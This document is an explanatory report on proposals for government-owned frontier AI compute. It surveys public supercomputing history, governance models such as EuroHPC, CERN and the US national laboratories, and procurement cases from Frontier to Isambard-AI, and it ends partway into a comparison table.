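# What publicly funded supercomputing teaches about government-owned frontier AI compute

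## What is being proposed, and what public computing is

Public compute is computing power that governments fund and make available to chosen users. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, counts vouchers that researchers spend with commercial cloud companies as well as supercomputers in national laboratories. Governments have run programmes of this kind since the 1960s, mainly for weapons design, weather forecasting and academic science. The newer idea is that governments should own or control "frontier compute", meaning computing on the scale that the leading AI developers use at a given date, which keeps rising.

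### How an AI supercomputer works

A supercomputer is a large number of processors working on one problem at once. Its processors sit in servers in a data centre, and fast cables connect them because in most big calculations each processor soon needs results from the others. Older machines relied on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that work through a few streams of instructions quickly, while AI machines rely on accelerators, which do many simple calculations in parallel. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw video games. Nvidia's GPUs need Nvidia's own software, CUDA, so a government that buys them also ties its users to Nvidia's programming tools.

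An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This can occupy thousands of chips for months. The chips have to combine their adjustments continually, so training slows when they are far apart. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge mentions an experiment in which even a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread across separate sites.

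Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes little computing per answer compared with training, and different data centres can serve different users independently. A popular service can still need an enormous amount of computing in total, and the amount grows when developers let a model work longer on a hard problem. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes this longer work as a second route to better performance. A government therefore needs one or a few very large clusters to train a frontier model, but it could spread its machines around the country to offer AI to its citizens.

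A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a machine is the number of FLOP it performs per second, usually written FLOPS. An exascale machine performs at least 10^18 operations a second. The standard supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit numbers, whereas AI training uses 16 bits or fewer, so one machine can have two valid speed ratings that differ several times over. A GPU-hour is the use of one accelerator for one hour, and is the usual unit for sharing out time. An H100-equivalent converts a mixed stock of chips into the number of H100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, with the same computing power. It helps compare generations of chip but does not measure how well the chips are connected.

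Nagar and Eaves estimate that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme for researchers, supplies about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or roughly 5,000 H100s at some 750 trillion operations per second each. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need about 840 years to do that, or 7.4 million GPU-hours. All 5,000 together would need two months at full speed, but more like four to six months in practice, because real training runs are much slower. The chips would also have to be in one place, and NAIRR's are not. Belfield thinks a run of 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, which would take the same 5,000 chips more than eight centuries even at full speed.

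### From weapons laboratories to AI research resources

Defence money paid for much of early supercomputing in the United States. Davies and Vipra give as examples the CDC 6600 and the ILLIAC IV, machines that the national laboratories used heavily. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore needed to calculate what happens inside a nuclear explosion, and few other customers had problems or budgets that large. University scientists mostly lacked access to supercomputers until 1985, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, began paying for supercomputer centres on campuses, including San Diego and Illinois.

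The Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, also built open-science machines at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois. Outside researchers apply for time on them through the INCITE programme. Oak Ridge's Frontier was the world's first exascale computer. The department has since turned towards AI with its Genesis Mission, which Burt (2026) describes in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

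European governments each kept national machines and also set up joint programs. From 2010, the PRACE partnership opened supercomputers to researchers across borders. In 2018, the EU and a group of member states set up the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, and they split its funding equally. Half of the computing time is reserved for EU-based researchers, and the states control the rest. Nagar and Eaves put EuroHPC's budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and note that companies may use the machines if they publish their results. Britain's main academic service was for years a series of machines named ARCHER at the University of Edinburgh. Britain later added the AI Research Resource, which is built around accelerators and has machines at Bristol and Cambridge.

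Davies and Vipra describe the older model of public computing as a few very large sites, open mostly to academics and government agencies, full of CPUs, and bought through procurement cycles that often ran for more than five years. These sites worked well for physics simulations but were poorly suited to the large language models that arrived in the late 2010s. Those models needed many GPUs, and the hardware changed faster than the procurement cycles could follow. Companies could buy new hardware fast enough to keep up, but universities could not. Researchers call this gap the "compute divide", and most of the proposals below start from it.

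### The proposals, in order of ambition

The modest schemes give more people time on machines and leave the building of frontier models to companies. NAIRR began as a pilot with 26 corporate and nonprofit partners. Federal laboratories opened some of their supercomputers, and firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia gave cloud credits and other resources. Davies and Vipra put the federal contribution at $30 million and the private one at $80 million. NAIRR itself owns very little, because the laboratories and companies keep and run their machines. Researchers, teachers, students, nonprofits and some small businesses use them. The programme is now getting a standing operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly, according to Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. The NSF is also spending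 $100 million on regional hubs, starting with ten, according to an August report by Bennet (2026), *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*.

Public money bought the British resource's dedicated AI machines, which universities host and run mainly for domestic researchers. California's CalCompute would be a public cluster for researchers and startups, but it has not been built. In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves found no specifics in the bill that proposed it (SB 53) beyond a commission to study the idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill the following month.

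A second group of authors wants a "public option", meaning AI that the state builds and runs alongside private AI, as a public health insurer might compete with private insurers. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, sets out the fullest version. It divides the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications, and proposes that the federal government own and operate parts of it. The government would build data centres, train models in them and organise public data. Sitaraman and Pascal insist that it also hire its own engineers instead of contracting the work out. By their standard, NAIRR is "not truly public" because it relies on the dominant AI firms for its computing. Government agencies would be the first users, and the paper leaves open whether anyone else could buy the service.

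In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (June 2026), the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier proposed that federal or state governments set up public institutions to develop and operate models for the general public, so that companies would have to match or beat a public baseline to win business. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss language model that public researchers trained on an existing public supercomputer. They admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance. This weakens the example, because a public baseline puts pressure on companies only if customers would switch to it.

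Europe's most detailed proposal is called "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly because none could afford its accelerators alone. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a European AI research council on similar lines. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues set out the requirements for such a body that September in *CERN for AI*, a report from the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. They argue that the body should own its chips, because renting from foreign cloud companies would bring back the dependence it is meant to end. They also argue that it should put the chips on one to five campuses, because a cluster spread across every member state would train models too slowly. They estimate the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

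The institution would have in-house teams and fund programmes at universities and companies. Its mission would be "trustworthy" AI, and Juijn and colleagues want it to back several neglected lines of research at once instead of copying the American companies. A follow-up, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, leaves ultimate control with member countries and suggests the same legal form as EuroHPC. The first members would be the EU, its close neighbours, and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Private firms could contribute money and rent spare capacity. The Commission has so far planned something looser, a Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could grow into the research half of the idea if well designed.

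Belfield starts from the same analogy but would not include rivals, as CERN can, because CERN does open physics and frontier AI has military uses. He proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which has one lead country, a main contractor, and allies in tiers according to what they pay. The partners would jointly buy the next generation of chips. The cluster would be in the United States, American security agencies would guard it, and companies with experience of such machines would help build and operate it. The US government would make the decisions, but allies would have a right to be consulted and could leave.

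Users in member countries could reach the finished model by sending requests to the central cluster or by using a copy run by a licensed company or agency in their own country. Belfield would begin with a pilot and build a bigger cluster for each generation of chips. If the project went well, chip makers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, perhaps eventually to nobody else, and private developers would have to join or work with older hardware. This would be a much larger intervention than the public option, which leaves private laboratories in business. Belfield ranks it the least feasible of the three routes he compares, behind private and purely national projects.

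He also thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the leading AI companies at market value would cost trillions and seizing them would face challenges in court. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes avoiding that cost by taking over the two companies only after a crash in which investors abandoned them. The government would then split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress and paying civil service salaries. The computing side would serve the public like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution and regulated charges.

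Neither company has failed, so this is a contingency plan. Belfield points out that all the frontier AI companies depend on partnerships with the big cloud companies for their machines. A state that took over a bankrupt AI developer under this plan would therefore get its staff, models and contracts, but not necessarily the data centres.

### Owning machines, owning shares and making rules

Public compute differs in the same way from government ownership of shares in AI companies, which often comes up in the same debate. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who is not Schneier's co-author, called for the government to take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and place it in a sovereign wealth fund. As Sanders and Schneier report the senator's argument, voting shares and half the board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens", and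 the returns would go to the public. This would give the state influence over the companies and a share of their earnings, but it would not give researchers computing time. Sanders and Schneier prefer to raise the money through taxes and shape the technology separately, through public models, because a government that profits from a company's share price has a reason to protect it.

Smaller stakes are already under discussion. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions reports of a 5% government holding in OpenAI, and wants any such holding to be passive and held in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He also gives the example of India, which may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. Under the country's AI programme, that support includes computing time.

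The government can regulate AI companies without owning computers or shares in the companies. Belfield treats regulation separately from his proposed partnership. He describes rules under which a company planning a training run above a threshold, then set at 10^26 FLOP, would notify the government, explain its security, report its large data centres and share its safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American version in January 2025, which shows that such rules depend much more on who holds office than on who owns the hardware. Sitaraman and Pascal also want rules modelled on railway and utility law. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would have to stay separate businesses, much as American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose freight they carried, and each would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

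So a government could own a cluster without regulating anyone, or regulate strictly without owning any compute. Most of the proposals here involve some mixture. Still, an argument for "public AI" may support only some of the three instruments. A good case for inspecting private laboratories, for example, does not by itself justify buying 200,000 chips.

### What people want public compute for

Five aims come up repeatedly: wider access for researchers and small firms, national competitiveness, sovereignty (not depending on foreign suppliers), safety, and accountability to the public. Programmes tend to claim several at once. Davies and Vipra see a tension between competitiveness and the broader public interest, and the details of the designs support their view.

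On access, the people Davies and Vipra interviewed said that most researchers and startups need a small group of GPUs on demand, with help using the software. A frontier training run needs nearly all of a huge cluster for months. Time spent on one use is not available for the other, so a machine that is excellent for a CERN for AI could be a poor one for a thousand university groups. Vouchers would suit those groups well and could also help domestic AI companies, but they would not advance sovereignty, because the money goes to commercial cloud providers, many of them foreign.

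Owning the machine helps with sovereignty only up to a point. The chips would still come from a supply chain that no European country controls, and under Belfield's plan an ally would be paying towards a cluster on American soil. Sanders and Schneier regard "sovereign AI" as largely a sales pitch by technology companies, which brings in public investment without guaranteeing public control. Buying the machine can also work against competitiveness. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees warned that governments that insist on AI-specific hardware have fewer suppliers to choose from and lose bargaining power.

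Safety and accountability conflict over how much to keep secret. Belfield wants security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which he says would involve vetted staff, restrictions on foreign travel, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones. Schneier and Sanders want public models to be open and transparent. Juijn and colleagues try to accommodate both goals by putting most research in an open tier and the sensitive part in a guarded one, so somebody would have to decide, project by project, what the public may see.

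## Who governs shared machines and big-science projects

A public AI project needs people with the authority to set its budget, choose its site and machines, appoint its director and, if necessary, close it. Governments have divided these powers in very different ways, and the differences matter most when an election or a dispute over the site threatens a project.

### The American national laboratories

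The Department of Energy owns the land, buildings and computers at laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, but contractors run them and employ nearly everyone who works there. Oak Ridge's contractor is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation. This arrangement, called government-owned, contractor-operated, dates from the wartime atomic bomb programme, when the Army relied on universities and companies to recruit scientists. It still lets a laboratory hire and pay people outside the civil service rules.

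Each year, the department requests money and the congressional appropriations committees decide how much it gets. If Congress misses the 1 October deadline, as it usually does, the laboratories are funded at roughly the previous year's level and generally cannot start new projects. For a large computer, the department decides which laboratory will host it and approves the project in stages, from the first statement of need to the finished machine. The laboratory's specialists write the specification and assess the bids. The contractor appoints the laboratory's director with the department's approval.

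The department can stop a project by refusing to approve its next stage, and it can replace the contractor, as it has done twice at Los Alamos since 2000. Congress votes on funding each year and can stop a project by ending its funding. It did this in 1993 to the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after part of the tunnel had been dug. Supercomputers have done better in these votes, probably because the weapons laboratories have needed them to check the nuclear stockpile since the United States stopped test explosions in 1992. A frontier AI machine might get similar protection if Congress saw it as a defence project, but one for university researchers probably would not.

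### EuroHPC

The European Union set EuroHPC's governing rules in a 2021 regulation, which the Council revised in 2024 and January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A governing board makes the main decisions. The European Commission has one seat and casts the EU's half of the votes as a single block. Each participating state, including some outside the EU such as Norway, also has a seat, and the states share the other half of the votes.

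The voting rules depend on the subject. On administrative matters, including the director and the office budget, each state has an equal vote, and a decision needs the EU's vote plus at least half of the states' votes. Among the states, only EU members vote on which machines to plan for and where to put them, and a decision needs the EU's vote plus the votes of 55% of those members, with at least 65% of their combined population. On the tender for a particular machine, the states that pay for it vote in proportion to what they pay, and a proposal needs 75% of all votes. The EU holds 50%, so it needs the support of contributors with at least half of the states' share. The Commission, voting for the EU, can therefore block any decision but needs support from the states to pass one.

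Under the 2021 regulation, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running a top-class supercomputer, and EuroHPC owns it. The host country, or group of host countries, pays the rest. For mid-range machines, the EU's limit is 35%, and EuroHPC and the host own the machine jointly. The EU and the host divide the computing time in proportion to what each pays.

To get a machine, a computing centre applies with its government's backing. The board compares the centres' experience, buildings and lifetime costs, and requires proof that the government has committed its share. Only EU countries can host a machine, so Britain, which joined EuroHPC in 2024, cannot. The 2021 text also barred a country that already had a large EuroHPC machine from competing for another until five years after it was selected to host the first.

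The Commission draws up a list of candidates for executive director after consulting the other members, and the board appoints one for four years, renewable once. The board can dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it. If states fail to pay, the Commission can cut or suspend the EU's contribution or start winding up the organisation. A state can leave on six months' notice but still owes what it had already agreed to pay.

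These rules suit machines that governments can afford to buy. The January 2026 amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, covers something much larger, the "AI gigafactory". In the draft that national delegations had settled by November 2025, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, a gigafactory would have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips and cost an estimated €3–5 billion. The EU would pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states would have to contribute at least as much. A consortium, normally including private companies, would pay the rest and all the running costs.

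If the EU paid its maximum and states paid the same, governments would cover about a third of the equipment and get about a third of the computing time. The consortium would manage the site. A public body of the Commission and the paying states would have to approve sensitive deals with foreign users, major changes in ownership or finance, and significant changes in the gigafactory's purpose. So as EuroHPC approaches frontier scale, it moves from owning machines to holding a minority share and a veto over a few decisions.

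### CERN

European governments founded CERN through a treaty, the *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (CERN, 1953), which opened for signature in Paris in July 1953 and came into force in September 1954. A council of member states governs the laboratory. It decides scientific and administrative policy, approves research programmes and adopts the budget, and each state has one vote (British treaty series text, FCDO, 1960). Contributions follow national income, so Germany pays many times as much as Bulgaria for the same vote.

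CERN's council appoints the director-general, normally for five years, and can dismiss them. The director-general has wide authority over staff and operations and proposes spending. The *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* requires the director-general to submit detailed estimates for the next year by 1 September, and to get a finance committee's permission to move money between budget headings. Scientists and management develop proposals for new accelerators, and the council accepts or rejects them.

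CERN differs from an American laboratory in that a formula in a treaty sets each member's share of the budget, though both need their budgets approved every year. A government that wants to pay less has to persuade the other members to shrink the whole budget or change the formula, or else leave CERN. The formula uses average income over several years, which softens the effect of a recession in any one country. The Centre for Future Generations points to CERN's minimum commitment of seven years as a model for AI. Withdrawals have been rare. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983.

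This protection has limits. In 1996 Germany, the largest contributor, wanted to pay less, and the council agreed to reduce everyone's contributions even as it approved the Large Hadron Collider. But the members negotiated the cut together and the collider went ahead, whereas a majority in the US Congress was enough to end the Texas machine.

### Direct control by a ministry: the Edinburgh exascale computer

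National bodies, rather than a council of states, govern Britain's national supercomputers. Ministers decide whether to build one, and the Treasury decides whether their department can pay for it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research money, owns the machine. A university hosts it and employs the computing centre's director. A minister can stop the project at any time before a supplier contract is signed, as one did with the Edinburgh project.

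In March 2023 the Conservative government promised £900 million for an exascale computer and the AI Research Resource (Coveney and Highfield, 2024, *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*). That October it chose the University of Edinburgh as the preferred site. The machine would be 50 times faster than any in the country, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*. By the July 2024 general election, the government had promised £800 million for Edinburgh and a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource, and the university had spent £31 million on a building.

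Labour won the election and shelved both spending plans within weeks. The science department said the previous government had promised the money but never put it in the budget, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* (August 2024). The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both accounts could be true, because one year's underspend would not pay for an £800 million machine. In November, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

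The same government revived it seven months later. On 11 June 2025 the chancellor confirmed "up to £750 million" for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. This time the money was part of a spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years.

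Builders started work in June 2026, according to *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. The building's frame was complete by September, but nobody has yet chosen the computer. EPCC (2026) reported in its autumn newsletter that the tender had opened at the end of July. It expects a winner in early 2027 and a working service in the first quarter of 2028. The site will have 24 megawatts of power for the machine, about 14 times Edinburgh Airport's average use.

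UKRI scheduled the closure of the existing national machine, ARCHER2, for November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, who had no vote on the decision, called it inexplicable. He did see one benefit in the delay, which has given researchers time to adapt much of their software to the GPUs that the new machine will use.

The project now has to survive another change of leadership, since a label on the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* dates the Starmer government "2024 to 2026". Cancelling the project a second time would cost much more than the first, because it now has a building, a tender and a multi-year budget. In June 2026 the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced a separate £750 million for another machine, a national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for next-generation AI chips. RCR Wireless' *UK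 pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) reported that this machine would also go to Edinburgh, by 2030.

The 2023 Edinburgh plan was easy to shelve because no outside party had a legal claim on the money. EuroHPC's rules address this weakness by requiring a government to prove that it has committed its share before the board picks its site, and by requiring EuroHPC and the host to sign a binding agreement before they buy anything. The Edinburgh plan would not have met the first requirement.

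### Why shared machines end up scattered

Partners make a project harder to cancel, but each wants something in return. In European science, states usually expect "fair return", which means getting back contracts worth roughly what they paid in. The European Space Agency makes this a formal rule. CERN applies a milder version, buying mainly on price but giving some preference to firms from member states that have won too little business. EuroHPC lets a state direct its research money to applicants from its own territory and veto uses of that money.

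Choosing sites causes more trouble than dividing contracts, because there are fewer sites to share out. In the late 1960s several CERN members offered land for the next large accelerator. None would give way, and the project stalled for years. The members agreed in 1971, after the British engineer John Adams proposed building it next to the existing laboratory near Geneva, so that no new country would become a host.

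EuroHPC's rules tend to spread machines across many sites, even when countries aren't in dispute. A country that pays for half of a machine at home gets half of its computing time, along with the jobs and expertise. A country without a machine can apply for time from the EU's half, so it gains little by helping to pay for another country's. The five-year bar then means the next machine goes to a different country. This makes sense if the aim is to build computing skills across Europe, but it is a poor way to assemble a frontier cluster, which needs its chips close together.

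CERN avoided the worst of this because its founders could not compromise by putting half of a circular accelerator in Germany and half in Italy. Negotiators can divide 100,000 AI chips among five countries, and the chips will still work, though less well for training.

### How far CERN's terms carry over to AI

CERN's convention bans military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Both terms were easy to accept because collider physics has few direct military uses. AI has more, and European law is already moving away from CERN's ban on military work. Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC's machines were to "focus on civilian applications", although the EU could request time for security and defence. The November 2025 draft removed that phrase and added "security use needs" to EuroHPC's mission.

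The publication rule is easier to keep, at least for weaker models. The Centre for Future Generations proposes three stages for a CERN for AI, which would at first release its models openly. When a model became too dangerous for that, for instance because it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the institution would license it to approved companies under security conditions. The most dangerous models would stay on the institution's own computers, and outsiders could use them only by sending requests. If AI keeps improving, more of the important work will fall into the last two stages, and the institution will become less like CERN.

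CERN also has no commercial rival, so a particle physicist who wants to use the best collider goes to Geneva. But the best machines for AI belong to companies, which pay far more than public laboratories. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wants freedom to set salaries, citing the EU AI Office's trouble hiring a lead scientific adviser.

Competition also reduces the value of a steady budget. An accelerator can do useful physics for decades, whereas the centre puts the average life of AI chips at four years. It allots about €25 billion of the first three years' budget to data centres. If half of that bought chips, replacing them every four years would cost about €3 billion a year, roughly twice CERN's annual budget. That would only keep spending level, while the companies are increasing theirs. CERN's constitution protects a fixed budget well, but a frontier AI laboratory would have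 to keep asking its members for more money.

### The proposed organs of a CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI* adapts this model. A Member Representative Board, with one politician from each member country, would sit at the top. The centre prefers open political control because it thinks a nominally neutral board of scientists would invite covert influence. Votes would depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The Commission might have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint and dismiss the executive director, admit new members and approve major decisions about expanding or releasing models. It would receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily management.

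Two groups of independent experts would advise it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategic questions, such as why a programme exists, and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to enlarge a programme or release a model. It would also help management write the safety and security rules and check that staff follow them. The politicians would appoint the first members of both boards. After that, members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval.

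The executive director would choose four other directors, for research, infrastructure, security and operations, and could overrule them. Below them, programme directors would run projects of five to seven years with considerable freedom, on the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency that gives individual managers money and wide discretion. Leadership would need permission from the Member Representative Board to add layers of management. A separate plan would list events, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability, that would automatically trigger tighter oversight.

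The design gives big contributors more say than CERN does, which should help persuade them to pay. It also gives the Commission much less power than it has in EuroHPC, even though the centre recommends the same legal form. The Commission would have to propose the founding regulation, and it may not want to give up half the votes for a tie-breaking seat.

The division between strategy and daily management is harder to defend. The centre borrows it from the European Space Agency, where a major decision usually takes years to prepare. In an AI laboratory, a model could acquire an unexpected ability halfway through a training run, between quarterly reports. Unless rules written in advance covered the case, the executive director would decide whether to continue. The safety rules and the list of triggers therefore matter more than who sits on the boards.

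### One central site or a distributed institute

Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, want a single pan-European research centre. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their argument that Europe needs to bring talent, computing and long-term public money together in one place under a treaty. They think current EU programmes fall short of this, and they object to officials calling something weaker a "CERN for AI".

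In April 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, which would provide computing, data and training to researchers in many fields. A distributed institute can use existing buildings, power connections and staff, and biologists and climate scientists can stay close to their own laboratories and data. More governments would also have a reason to contribute, since more of them would host part of it.

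Researchers can use a supercomputer remotely, so a scientist in Lisbon loses little if the machine is in Finland. Supporters of a single site can make this point in reply, but it weakens their case for moving the researchers there too. They have to argue separately that AI researchers make faster progress when they work side by side, and the success of the big American laboratories gives some support to that claim.

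CERN supports the case for either a single site or a distributed institute. Its accelerators are in one place, but some 170 computing centres in about 40 countries store and analyse the data. They can share the work because computers can process the record of each particle collision independently. Much scientific use of AI is similar, so a distributed institute would serve it well. Training a frontier model, however, needs one large cluster. A single site is also easier to secure, because guards and vetted staff have only one place to protect.

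So the choice depends largely on whether Europe wants to apply AI across the sciences or build frontier models, and the two camps partly have different goals in mind. The Centre for Future Generations would keep the guarded tier at a central hub and spread most of the open tier among partner institutions. The November 2025 gigafactory draft offers another compromise by allowing a gigafactory to span several countries if at least one site is large enough to qualify as a gigafactory by itself. That would preserve one large cluster, although the draft also allows EU money to go to a site in each participating country.

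## How governments buy, rent and share supercomputers

The Edinburgh computer should enter service about a year and a half after its tender opened, if its builders keep to schedule. American national laboratories usually need about five years because they order machines whose chips nobody has made yet. Ordering that early gives them a say in the design, but any delay at the chip maker also delays the computer.

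### How Oak Ridge bought Frontier

A laboratory that wants a new computer must first persuade the US Department of Energy that it needs one. The department's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), the current version of its rules for large projects, requires five approvals, or "critical decisions", for any project above $50 million. At the first, officials accept that there is a need, without choosing a machine to meet it. At the second, they compare the options and set a cost range. At the third, they fix the budget, schedule and required performance against which the department will later judge the project. The main purchase and building work can begin only after the fourth. At the fifth, officials confirm that the project is complete.

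Officials can merge stages when a project is simple. They can also delegate their authority for projects below $300 million to the contractor that runs the laboratory, but a flagship supercomputer costs more than that. In 2018 the department expected to pay $400–600 million for each of its next exascale machines, according to Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018).

Chip makers take several years to design a processor, so the department starts paying them before it asks for bids on a machine. Its PathForward programme, which began in 2017, gave six companies $258 million for exascale research, and the companies added at least $172 million of their own. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New Frontiers Request For Proposal Technical Requirements* invites companies to do similar research for machines after 2028. The companies can sell the resulting products to anyone, which is partly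 why they agree to share the cost.

The tender for Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer came out in April 2018, jointly with one for a machine at Lawrence Livermore, before either laboratory had the money. Oak Ridge planned a lease-to-own deal, in which a finance company buys the computer and the laboratory pays in instalments until it owns it. This spreads the cost over several annual budgets, but the laboratory pays interest. Frontier was due to arrive from the third quarter of 2021, according to TOP500's *DOE Shifts Exascale Plans into High Gear*.

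Oak Ridge announced in May 2019 that it had chosen Cray to build Frontier with AMD's chips. It then had about two years to remove an old supercomputer and rebuild the room's power and cooling while AMD finished the processors. The cabinets arrived in the second half of 2021, and Frontier topped the world ranking in June 2022.

Frontier still had to pass its acceptance tests. In these tests, a laboratory checks individual parts, runs real scientific programs, and then keeps the whole machine busy for weeks to see how often it fails. The supplier usually gets its final payments only when the machine passes. A few research teams, which have spent years adapting their software, use the machine before other researchers. Frontier opened fully to users in April 2023, five years after the tender.

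Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who left a department laboratory for the AI industry, thinks this is much too slow for AI. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, his 2024 response to a proposed federal AI programme, he asks what Oak Ridge gained by ordering in 2018. If it had waited until 2020 and chosen chips closer to production, it might have had its machine on the same date with fewer technical surprises. He accepts that moving faster costs more for the same performance. He also points out that Elon Musk's company xAI, working with Nvidia, went from the first rack of servers to the first computing job in under three weeks.

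The xAI figure overstates industry's advantage, because it leaves out preparing the site, which took xAI about four months in all, and because xAI was buying chips that Nvidia already sold. But the second reason supports Lockwood's argument. Most of Frontier's five years were spent waiting for new technology, and a laboratory that wants computing power for AI can often buy existing technology.

Oak Ridge is nevertheless replacing Frontier in much the same way. It opened the tender for the next machine, Discovery, in July 2024 and expected delivery in 2027 or early 2028 (ExecutiveGov, 2024). When the department announced the suppliers in October 2025, it expected delivery in 2028 and users in 2029.

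### Aurora, Blue Waters and the K computer

Argonne ordered the Aurora supercomputer from Intel in 2015, for delivery in 2018. Intel then abandoned the processor the design depended on. In 2017 the Department of Energy and Intel agreed to turn the order into a much larger exascale machine for 2021. The new design relied on a kind of GPU that Intel had never made, and manufacturing problems delayed the machine again. Intel and its partners installed the last of the hardware in June 2023, and Argonne opened Aurora to researchers in January 2025, about seven years after the original delivery date.

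Intel took a $300 million charge on its government business at the end of 2021, which most observers attributed to Aurora. The department eventually got a far more powerful but more expensive machine than it had first ordered. Researchers lost time because they had to work on older computers and on Polaris, a smaller machine with Nvidia chips that Argonne bought from HPE in the meantime. The 2018 exascale tender gave Argonne the option of upgrading or replacing Aurora, but Argonne stayed with Intel. By then it had few good alternatives, because another supplier would have needed years to design a rival machine.

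In 2007, the National Science Foundation granted $208 million for Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that IBM was to build with a new processor and network. IBM withdrew in August 2011, when the university's new computer building was already standing, saying the technology had become more complicated and expensive than it had expected. It returned the roughly $30 million it had received and took back its equipment.

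The university signed a $188 million contract with Cray that November, and Blue Waters entered full service in March 2013. The science agency got its money back but lost well over a year. IBM absorbed its losses on the contract, although the Pentagon's research agency had earlier given it $244 million to develop the underlying technology. IBM later sold smaller machines of the same design to weather services. Cray could step in quickly because it built Blue Waters largely from a product line it already sold.

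Japan's K computer was originally planned in two halves. Fujitsu was developing one around conventional processors, while NEC and Hitachi were developing the other around vector processors, which apply each instruction to a long row of numbers. NEC was losing a lot of money in the recession and pulled out in May 2009, before the expensive manufacturing stage, and Hitachi left with it. The state research institute RIKEN then dropped the vector half and asked Fujitsu to build the whole machine.

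K was the fastest computer in the world by June 2011 and opened to users in September 2012, roughly on schedule. The government lost the money it had put into the unused design. NEC and Hitachi wrote off their own work but avoided a much larger manufacturing bill. Paying for two designs let the project survive when one of them failed, though it had looked wasteful.

The Aurora and Blue Waters contracts protected the public's money better than they protected the schedule. A fixed price makes the supplier pay for its own mistakes, but a supplier facing a large enough loss may withdraw or deliver late. This would be a poor arrangement for a government training AI models, because a refund would not make up for the years its competitors spent training theirs, and the machine would lose value during the delay.

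### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The University of Bristol got Isambard-AI in less than half the time Frontier took. Ministers responded to its proposal in August 2023, according to Alam (2024), one of the machine's builders. Bristol invited bids on 13 September and gave companies two weeks to reply. HPE was the only bidder, and the university finished its evaluation by 2 October. The public contract notice, the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI* (2023), lists the value of the resulting contract as £175.9 million before VAT.

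| Stage | Frontier | Isambard-AI |
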